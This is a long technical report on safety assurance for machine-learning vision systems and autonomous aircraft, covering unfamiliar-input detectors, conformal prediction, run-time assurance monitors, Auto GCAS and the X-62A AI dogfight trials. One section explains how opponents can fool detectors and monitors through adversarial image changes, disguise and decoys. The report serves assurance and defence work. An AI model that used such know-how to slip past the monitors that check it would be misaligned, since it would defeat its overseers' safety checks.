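| Monitor | Errors caught per 1,000 images | Correct answers rejected per 1,000 | Errors as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
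| Approach path | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected 408 images in 1,000, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors. Only the monitor inside the network did much better than chance. The approach-path monitor predicted errors poorly, but it has another justification, since the network is not guaranteed to work outside the permitted path.

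Dario and colleagues also degraded the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. Under light random noise, the image-property monitor rejected 998 images in 1,000, including 679 with correct answers. Under medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 60 of 386 errors. They argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare disturbances, but a boat on a foggy coast would encounter fog every week. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

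Other recent results are just as uneven. Researchers usually score detectors with the same pairwise count that measures discrimination, here between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) compares 13 methods on 12 kinds of anomaly. Its own detector, which combines several signals, came first on 11 of them, but it scored 0.82 for one kind of anomaly in small photographs and 0.54 for another. On a set of census records, every method was close to chance. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing detectors are strongly biased toward particular datasets. A detector can therefore have a high average score and still barely detect some kinds of unfamiliar input.

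### Radar images of unseen vehicles

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing military target recognisers are designed on the assumption that they will meet only the types they were trained on. A network trained on seven types of vehicle has to label an eighth as one of those seven. The group, which includes researchers from the US Army's laboratory, added a component that can reject unknown types. The resulting system did better than many earlier methods on a set of military vehicle images and a set of ordinary photographs.

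Much of the research uses MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on seven randomly chosen types and tested whether it could detect that the other three were unfamiliar. They also tested it on synthetic radar images, random noise and handwritten digits. Raising the number of training examples per type from 1 to 25 made it much better at detecting the three unseen vehicles but hardly changed its performance on the other unfamiliar images. The result for the vehicles matters more to an army, because an enemy's new vehicle will look more like a known one than like a handwritten digit.

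Detectors can also reject images that the classifier handles well. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a test with a threshold that flagged between 1 and 2 per cent of a reference set of 10,000 radar images. The same method flagged between 45 and 94 per cent of a related set of 1,345 images, depending on the network and the settings, although the networks classified that set very well on average.

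*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) uses MSTAR and a newer collection to examine whether networks recognise the vehicle itself or rely partly on the ground around it. If they rely on the ground, they may not detect that a vehicle is new when the ground is familiar. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes a related criticism, that earlier detectors generalised poorly because they overlooked how real targets scatter radar waves.

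Some systems withhold answers more often where their performance has fallen. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a classifier of civilian road vehicles that gives no answer when its confidence is low. In new surroundings, it gave no answer for 25 per cent of minivans, up from 2.4 per cent, but for only 7.1 per cent of passenger cars, up from 5.5 per cent. Minivans were also the type on which its performance had fallen most.

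### Conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the boat stops relying on its own answer. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases and provides a mathematical guarantee.

The navy first collects 99 images of vessels whose types it knows and which the network has not trained on. The error score for each image is 1 minus the confidence that the network gave to the true type. If a vessel is a fishing boat and the network gave "fishing boat" 80 per cent, the error score is 0.2. For n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

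(n + 1)(1 − α)

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10 per cent allowed error, this is 100 × 0.9, so the navy takes the 90th smallest score.

Suppose that score is 0.70. For each new vessel, the boat lists every type whose error score would be at most 0.70, that is, a confidence of at least 30 per cent. If the confidences are 75 per cent for a fishing boat, 20 for a merchant ship and 5 for a warship, the list contains only "fishing boat". If they are 50, 38 and 12, it contains "fishing boat" and "merchant ship", so the boat calls its operator.

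The list contains the true type at least 90 per cent of the time on average, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Under that condition, when the new vessel's error score is ranked with the 99 old scores, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. In 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold, so the true type is on the list. This holds however good or bad the network is, but a bad network gets a high threshold and produces long lists.

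The 90 per cent figure holds only on average. The 99 images may be unusually easy or hard, so the true figure for one particular boat would typically lie between about 84 and 95 per cent. The figure is also an average across all types of vessel. If 50 vessels in 1,000 are warships, the lists could omit the true type for every warship and for 50 other vessels and still be right 90 per cent of the time. The navy can set a separate threshold for warships if it has enough images of them.

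The guarantee also does not limit selective risk, the error rate among cases the boat decides alone. Of 1,000 lists, 600 might contain a single type, with 90 of those wrong, while 10 of the 400 longer lists omit the true type. The total of 100 misses in 1,000 meets the guarantee, but the boat is wrong in 15 per cent of the 600 cases it decides alone.

A stricter guarantee requires more data. An allowed error of 1 per cent requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest of their scores. An allowed error of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 cases.

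### When new cases differ from the old ones

On another coast, 30 per cent of vessels might have error scores above 0.70, so the lists would contain the true type only 70 per cent of the time. The boat could not detect the change directly, because calculating an error score requires the true type. Longer lists might be a clue, but the system produces a short list when it is confidently wrong.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, derived a formula for how such a guarantee weakens. Their monitor has to raise an alarm by the time a vision network's error becomes too large. The probability that it fails to do so is at most

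δ + 1/(m + 1) + D

Here δ is a tolerance that the engineers choose, m is the number of calibration runs in which the vision network failed, and D measures how much the conditions in which the network fails differ between calibration and use. D is 0 if the conditions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. With δ = 0.08 and m = 49, the monitor misses at most 10 per cent of failures when D is 0. If D is 0.3, the limit rises to 40 per cent, and if D is 1 there is no guarantee. Engineers can't calculate D for conditions they know nothing about.

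Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor in a flight simulator, on an aircraft that had to taxi within 6 metres of the runway's centre line. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and then exposed it to darkness, rain and snow. An autoencoder measured how unfamiliar the images were, and an alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more.

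The share of missed failures stayed below the promised limit at every setting tested. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80 per cent of the runs that ended in braking would otherwise have failed. These are good results from little data, but the calibration runs had the same mix of weather as the test runs, so D was 0 by design. The guarantee wouldn't cover smoke, which was in neither set.

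*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns in advance that an aircraft will exceed a safety limit. Its developers calibrated it on 50 simulated flights that broke the limit and tested it on 500 flights, repeating the process with ten calibration sets. The miss rate stayed below the theoretical maximum. Such experiments show that the mathematics works when its assumption holds, but they provide no evidence that it will hold in a war.

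### TaxiNet and its monitors

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aimed to keep evidence about a learning system up to date after deployment. According to Control Engineering's *Autonomous systems need a degree of trust to work*, the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, argued that existing assurance methods assume that deployed systems don't learn. One test case was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft steer itself along a runway or taxiway.

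TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version with about 100 layers and more than two million learned parameters. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Researchers at Berkeley received the network without being told which images Boeing had used to train it, and varied the clouds and the aircraft's starting position in a simulator.

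In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added a guard to a smaller, 24-layer version of the network. They searched for patterns of values inside the network that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the guard rejects the image and the system takes another. After several rejections in a row, the system stops.

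Of 11,108 test images, 82.1 per cent passed the guard. The researchers sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, and counted how often the network chose the right band. It was right about position for 62 per cent of all images and 66 per cent of those that passed. For heading, the figures were 70 and 76 per cent. Their tables show that the guard rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading and 840 with a right one. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 600 heading errors. The guard therefore detected errors better than chance, but it missed two thirds of the heading errors.

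They then calculated that, with the guard, the aircraft would be less likely to leave the taxiway and would have only a very small chance of stopping. The second result depends on the questionable assumption that every new image has an 82.1 per cent chance of passing, whatever happened to the one before. Ten rejections in a row would then occur about once in 30 million attempts, but glare or fog that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues also state that their analysis assumes no distribution shift, so it leaves out the conditions in which a guard would be most useful.

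An estimation error of a metre may be harmless when the aircraft is at the centre line and serious when it is at the runway's edge. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) therefore trained a detector on images that would lead TaxiNet's controller off the runway, instead of on images with large estimation errors. It found that a detector based on the size of the error was too optimistic in some positions. In the simulated cases described in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), the unmonitored controller left the runway, while a version that slowed down after each warning stayed on it. For the patrol boat, the equivalent would be to train the detector on mistakes that lead to trouble, instead of on largely harmless ones such as confusing two kinds of trawler.

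### Forecasting one's own performance

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme funded research on getting machines to predict how well they will do a task before starting it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists the programme's four measures: coverage (whether the system has identified everything that affects its competence), correctness (whether it correctly identifies the effect of each influence), fidelity (whether its predictions of its own performance are accurate) and reliability (whether it maintains the level it states).

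In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) report results from the defence company BAE Systems. They used a driving simulator to generate 80,000 images of obstacles in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, then trained a network on half of them to estimate distances. A second program learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and which groups of internal values, called strategies, normally went with each condition. If a dark image produced a strategy that the network normally used in sunshine, the program could warn that the estimate was suspect.

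The program scored over 95 per cent for coverage. It predicted the network's strategy correctly 90 per cent of the time, or 100 per cent when it could forecast a spread of likely strategies instead of one. Fidelity was 80 per cent with a coarse description of the conditions and 99 per cent with the full one. Planer and Sierchio explain how the program would suggest an alternative when failure was likely, but report no measured result for reliability. All the images came from one simulator, so the high scores apply to kinds of weather that the program had already encountered. They do not show how it would perform with a road surface or a sensor fault that the simulator lacks.

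The US Navy has funded university research on robots that assess their own proficiency. One method in this field, assumption-alignment tracking, has the robot check repeatedly whether its programmers' assumptions still hold. The patrol boat might check that its radar updates every second and that the current is below 2 metres per second. If several assumptions fail, the boat lowers its forecast of its own performance. The method can detect problems that any image detector would miss, but can check only assumptions that somebody wrote down.

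*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) instead has the robot simulate each task 100 times before attempting it. The robot compares the good outcomes with the bad ones and reports its confidence to its operator on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Such a forecast can become outdated during the task, so the DARPA-funded method in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) makes the robot assess itself again when its observations depart from its predictions.

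Rehearsal cannot reveal hazards that are missing from the simulator. If the robot's simulator contains no mud, all 100 runs may succeed, and the robot will report very good confidence before getting stuck. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because judging a performance takes some of the same skill as performing well. High self-confidence is no evidence that the self-assessment is valid. For both the robot and the patrol boat, testers have to compare the forecasts with results from outside the system's own model.

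### What software can learn from familiar examples alone

Unfamiliar inputs are by definition missing from the training data, so it isn't obvious that software can learn to detect them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 mathematical study of this question. They call detection learnable if a single method, given enough training examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

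Detection isn't learnable without restrictions on the combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data, because the two can overlap. For example, trawlers and a new kind of decoy might produce identical images. The detector does best to accept all such images if 10 per cent of them show decoys, and to flag them all if 90 per cent do. The training images contain no decoys, so the detector can't learn from them which case applies.

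Detection can be impossible even without overlap. For example, a detector that sees only a vessel's length might be trained on fishing boats between 10 and 30 metres long. Unfamiliar vessels might have lengths that fall in small gaps between those of the fishing boats, such as exactly 17.3 metres. No finite set of examples can show whether a gap is real or whether a fishing boat of that length hasn't been seen yet. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs. For standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

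Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are far too many possible images for any method to train on a sizeable share of them. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, the size TaxiNet uses, consists of 216,000 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if engineers can rule out any that fall within some minimum distance of a familiar one. For example, if unfamiliar vessels are always at least 20 metres longer than any fishing boat, the detector can flag any length more than 20 metres from every example it has seen. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all fishing boats and flag all other vessels. If the familiar inputs also lie within a limited range,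 engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise, the method still works with enough examples, but no single number is enough for every case.

Garov and Chaudhuri find that other assumptions also help, such as assuming that one of the two groups is spread smoothly rather than concentrated at isolated points. Lack of overlap alone is not enough, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

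The impossibility results therefore rule out a universal detector, as Fang and colleagues conclude, but not useful detectors in restricted cases. A navy could reasonably expect to detect a lens covered in salt, because its images differ greatly from those of a clean lens. A new class of warship that resembles a known merchant ship is much harder to detect as unfamiliar. The theory also explains why detectors score well on random noise, which is far from any real image. Whether an actual detector meets the distance condition depends on how it measures distance, and engineers can test that only with unfamiliar examples they already have.

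### Deliberate deception

An opponent can deliberately seek inputs that a detector misses. Small, calculated changes to an image can fool a network while leaving its confidence high. Dario and colleagues class such attacks as errors on familiar data, because the altered image still resembles the training images. A monitor of brightness or edges may therefore miss the change. A monitor inside the network might catch it, but their tests used blur, fog and noise and did not include attacks.

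Comparing several networks offers only limited protection, since a change to the input that causes one to make a mistake often does the same to others trained on the same data. Recalibration doesn't help, because the confidence percentages are accurate only for cases like those the engineers used. The conformal guarantee fails for the same reason, since it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and an opponent who picks the cases deliberately violates that assumption.

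Disguising a vessel does not require any calculation. If a smuggler repaints his boat to look like an ordinary trawler, the detector may find nothing unfamiliar. He could also scatter harmless but strange objects in the water so that the autonomous boat keeps calling its operator. A more sensitive detector would catch more disguises but make this second trick easier.

Checking a network's output against independent facts gives an opponent more to falsify. If the camera image suggests a 15-metre trawler and the radar measures 60 metres, something is wrong, however confident the network is. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies a similar idea to landing aircraft. The network estimates where the runway's corners are in the image and how uncertain each estimate is. The system then checks whether the corners fit the runway's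 known shape. The uncertainties were well calibrated on normal images, though slightly too small. The developers didn't design the check to resist an enemy, and a false image with consistent corners would pass it.

### Reassessing a certificate in service

A certificate also depends on assumptions that may stop being true while a machine is operating. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that an autonomous system should check whether it is still within the limits under which an authority certified it. The researchers, led from the University of Liverpool, call this self-certification, though they don't expect the system to issue itself a new certificate.

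The design has a central decision-making program and four models. The safety model holds the limits and assumptions from the original certification. The self model describes the machine's parts and how each should behave. The task model contains the machine's goals and schedule, and the interaction model lists the information it must give people. Monitors compare events with these models and alert the central program, which can change the plan, switch to other equipment or stop. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the program can stop relying on it. Wrong values are harder to detect when the sensor sends them at the expected rate.

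The main example is a drone that has to send its status to a ground station at least once a second. In its self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers that the drone can't send and is therefore violating its safety requirement. This doesn't follow from the self model, because a drone with a damaged antenna may have lost only the ability to receive, as Fisher and colleagues suggest a few lines later. Acting on the monitor's inference, the drone might make an unnecessary emergency landing. The self model should have described sending and receiving separately, and a model checker could find such mistakes before flight.

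The proposal is sensible, and it fits high-level programs with explicit beliefs better than learned vision, but it included no experiment. Engineers would also have to write the first monitors by hand, because safety documents are long and informal. The drone could then detect that it had crossed a limit stated in those documents, but not that the documents were missing a necessary limit.

### Counting kinds of unfamiliarity

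Every successful test described here used a list of unfamiliar inputs: certain kinds of weather, certain image faults, and three vehicle types held back from a set of ten. More trials with the same list give more precise error rates for those inputs but little evidence about others. For a claim about unfamiliar inputs in general, each kind of input counts as only one trial.

If a detector passed tests against 12 kinds, the formula for failure-free trials would support only the claim that it fails against fewer than about 22 per cent of kinds. Even that claim would require testers to pick the 12 at random from a list of every kind the boat will ever meet, and nobody has such a list. A specification can require a monitor to miss at most 10 per cent of vision failures in rain, snow and darkness. Sinha and colleagues have verified a claim of that form in simulation, but no experiment has verified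 that a machine is aware of its limits in general.

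## Flight trials and software that overrides the controller

If nobody can verify that a learned controller will detect its own errors, engineers can use run-time assurance, which means adding separate, simpler software that overrides the controller before an error becomes dangerous. The US Air Force has flown such software on fighters with human pilots and on one flown by machine-learned programs. The trials exposed the software to real weather, vibration and sensor noise, which most laboratory experiments leave out.

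### The monitor and the backup

Run-time assurance has four parts. The primary controller does the job, and it can be a neural network that nobody has verified. A monitor tracks the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and the command that the primary controller proposes. A backup controller does something simple, such as stopping the boat, and engineers verify it thoroughly. A switching rule determines whose command the machine carries out. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes a common version of the rule as

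u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u_act = u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the primary controller's command, u_b is the backup's, and u_act is the one that reaches the engine and rudder.

The monitor needs no information about how the primary controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. They add that the method is meant to increase confidence in a system whose primary controller is already somewhat trustworthy.

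The safe set contains only the states from which the machine can still avoid breaking the rule. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because a crash is inevitable.

For the patrol boat, let d be the distance to its boundary, v its speed toward the boundary and a the rate at which it can brake. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the margin is

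h(x) = d − v²/(2a)

where x stands for the state, here d and v together. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. To stay in it, the boat has to meet a barrier condition: whenever h(x) = 0, h must not be falling, or

dh/dt ≥ 0

Under full braking, d shrinks at v metres per second. The speed falls by a every second, so the stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at the same rate. The two changes cancel, so h stays at zero and the boat stops exactly at the boundary. Engineers can therefore prove that the boat never crosses the boundary, whatever the primary controller was trying to do, by checking what happens at the edge of the safe set.

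A real boat takes time to respond. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 0.5 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop. If the brakes take 2 seconds to act, it covers another 20 metres first, so the monitor has to switch at 120 metres. If the measured position may also be wrong by 30 metres, the monitor has to switch at 150 metres.

| Conditions | Before braking starts | Braking | Position error | Total |
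|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position, braking as modelled | 20 m | 100 m | 0 m | 120 m |
| Position wrong by up to 30 m | 20 m | 100 m | 30 m | 150 m |
| Same, with a fouled propeller (0.4 m/s²) | 20 m | 125 m | 30 m | 175 m |
| Same, with a 4-second delay | 40 m | 125 m | 30 m | 195 m |

A monitor that switched at 150 metres could let the boat in the last row run 45 metres over the boundary, even if engineers had proved the monitor's code correct. The guarantee depends on the sensors and the braking model. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. If an enemy shifted the boat's satellite-derived position by a kilometre, the 30-metre allowance would be worthless, and the monitor would still report a comfortable margin.

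The backup also has to end in a state the machine can maintain. A ground vehicle can stop and wait. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A current can carry the patrol boat over the boundary after it has stopped, so its backup would have to hold position or steer back.

Switching from one controller to another can be abrupt. A gentler method, the control barrier function, corrects the primary controller's command only as much as necessary. It applies a stricter condition throughout the safe set, for instance

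dh/dt ≥ −0.1 h

so that the margin can shrink by at most a tenth of its value per second. Leaving out the delay and the position error, a boat travelling at 10 metres per second could hold its speed at 200 metres from the boundary. At 150 metres it would have to brake at 0.25 m/s² or more, and at 100 metres at the full 0.5.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that filters using the gentler method can chatter, meaning that the command flips rapidly back and forth, and that they need more onboard computing. A third option, blending the two controllers' commands, is hard to verify because control passes gradually from one to the other. The paper favours plain switching for machines with little computing power, though it also proposes its own switching design. With switching, if the boat returns to its primary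 controller as soon as the margin is positive, that controller may take it straight back towards the boundary, so some designs keep the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as run-time assurance with a person as the primary controller.

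Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system took over now, rather than storing a safe set calculated in advance. The predicted recovery consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. The system compares this path with the highest terrain at each distance ahead, taken from a digital map, and takes over when the path comes too close to the terrain.

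The designers ranked their requirements, according to Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing by the project's NASA manager:

1. Do no harm: manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that it won't make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Hobbs and colleagues' theory reverses the order, requiring the override first to keep the machine safe and only then to stay as close as possible to the primary controller's commands. Auto GCAS checks the integrity of its data and, under the first rule, should not intervene unless those data are reasonably certain to be sound. The design therefore allows some crashes that a system that intervened more readily might have prevented.

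That order makes sense because pilots can reject a system that interrupts them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote that flying into the ground was the leading cause of aircraft losses in the US Air Force despite a decade of work on warning systems. Pilots got so many false warnings that they learned to ignore them or switched the systems off. Auto GCAS avoids this by acting very late. According to Aviation Today (2018), it takes control only after it is too late for a pilot to react, and gives control back once the aircraft is clear.

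Testers had to show that the system would act in a dive toward a mountain but not in ordinary low flying. Skoog's test plan used separate flights for each. To test collision avoidance, crews aimed the aircraft at smooth ground and at mountains, in dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted. They measured the danger in seconds of remaining reaction time, because a distance that is ample in a shallow dive may be far too short in a steep one. They simulated every run first, started with at least 4 seconds of reaction time, and worked down through 3 and 2 seconds to a minimum of 1.5. A crew that became uncomfortable could stop the sequence earlier.

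To test for nuisance activations, the plan called for structured low-level flights, then unstructured ones, then an assessment under operational conditions. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. On the last flight, the test aircraft flew so low that an engineer on board saw dirt rising from the desert floor, and the system did not intervene.

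The recoveries are strong evidence for the kinds of dive the crews flew, because each one tested the navigation, the map and the autopilot together. The flight hours are weaker evidence about nuisance activations. Even if the system had never intervened needlessly in all 141 hours, the usual formula would support only a claim of less than one nuisance activation per 47 hours.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by about 2020, and the total may well be higher now. These were real emergencies rather than tests. Calculating the share of emergencies in which the system worked would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, Aviation Week reports.

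### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning in 2022 but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that leaving the trips unchanged kept every test at what the school calls low risk, no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

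DARPA used the X-62A to test whether machine-learned programs, or agents, could fight another fighter at close range. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in simulation and is scored on the results. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Before live flight, an agent was expected to score a kill in more than 90 per cent of fights when attacking and be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent when defending. Engineers then ran it on real aircraft hardware on the ground before it flew.

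Those simulations at first left out the airframe's structural limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, and that before the live flights engineers added rules against breaking the aircraft. Fighter pilots don't need to be told this, so the engineers had to write down an assumption that had gone unstated.

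The school flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop. Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The total number of flights may be higher, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights took place before the dogfights began.

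In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally met its opponent nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from meeting. According to Shield AI, the conditions for breaking off a fight include descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any time, and Kohler reports that they never did so during the dogfights.

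This is impressive, but it supports only a narrow claim. Automatic safety trips are distinct from pilot takeovers, and Kohler does not report how many trips occurred. Shield AI describes its goal as "near-zero safety violations", which allows for a few. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a takeover, that would support only a claim that the takeover rate was below about 13 per cent per flight. In these trials, engineers revised the agents from one flight to the next.

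The trials revealed faults that simulation had missed. Pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Shield AI built this limit into the training and says precision and safety improved at once. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the agents fought well, because DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, declined to say who won, citing classification.

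In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while an AI agent flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His willingness to get in is evidence that he trusted the agent, but the ride adds only one flight to the evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

The early trials also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors, fly in contested surroundings, face uncooperative opponents or attempt missions other than air-to-air ones. Trials in April 2026 began to fill the first gap, with agents using an infrared sensor to find and intercept live targets. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026)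 reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the school meanwhile tested stronger safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operating limits set by its users, and installed a third-party supplier's agent on the X-62A.

The work has since moved from one special aircraft to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an F-16 fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The next stage involves several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. DARPA's James Valpiani says "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in such fights and how far it can be trusted.

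### Aircraft with nobody on board

The Air Force plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). The main type is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that accompanies crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A had made its first test flight by October 2025, and the company stressed that it was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

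By September 2026, General Atomics' FQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters, although *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) describes real teaming trials as still to come. In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit for the first time. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile by early December. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the jets were taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

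A first flight or launch shows only that the aircraft can do something once. To work out a failure rate, testers need to know the number of attempts, the conditions and every occasion on which a person or a monitor intervened. The missile launch is evidence that the weapon separates cleanly from its bay, but not of how software chooses targets.

The results from the X-62A also apply only in part to uncrewed jets. Its safety trips steady the aircraft and then rely on a pilot in the cockpit, and Auto GCAS likewise returns control to a pilot. An uncrewed jet needs a backup that works for as long as the problem lasts, perhaps with its radio link jammed. In peacetime it could circle over the test range until someone fixed the problem, but over enemy territory, circling in one place is among the more dangerous things an aircraft can do. A safe set for war would have to account for missile batteries,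 but nobody knows their exact positions and the mathematics cannot supply them.

### What a monitor can check

A minimum height is easy to monitor because the aircraft has instruments that measure height, the rule is a single inequality, and neither depends on the learned agent. The same is true of maximum speed, structural load and the patrol boat's boundary. The trials provide good evidence on these properties because testers could check compliance against an independent measurement.

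Separation between aircraft is harder. Hobbs and colleagues write the rule for a wingman that must stay 30 metres from its leader at the same height as

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

where x and y are positions, L is the leader and W the wingman. (The safe set is smaller, because a wingman 31 metres away may be closing too fast to turn aside.) In a trial both aircraft can report where they are. An enemy aircraft won't, so the monitor has to rely on radar or a camera, and if a neural network interprets the camera image, the monitor depends on the kind of software it is there to check.

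Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a rule that doesn't depend on correct identification. A rule that a patrol boat must keep 500 metres from unidentified vessels won't be applied if the boat wrongly identifies one. Requiring the boat to keep 500 metres from every vessel means it only needs a radar range, though it can no longer approach a vessel to identify it. An opponent can also exploit firm rules. Two or three well-placed fishing boats could push the patrol boat off its search track without breaking any law.

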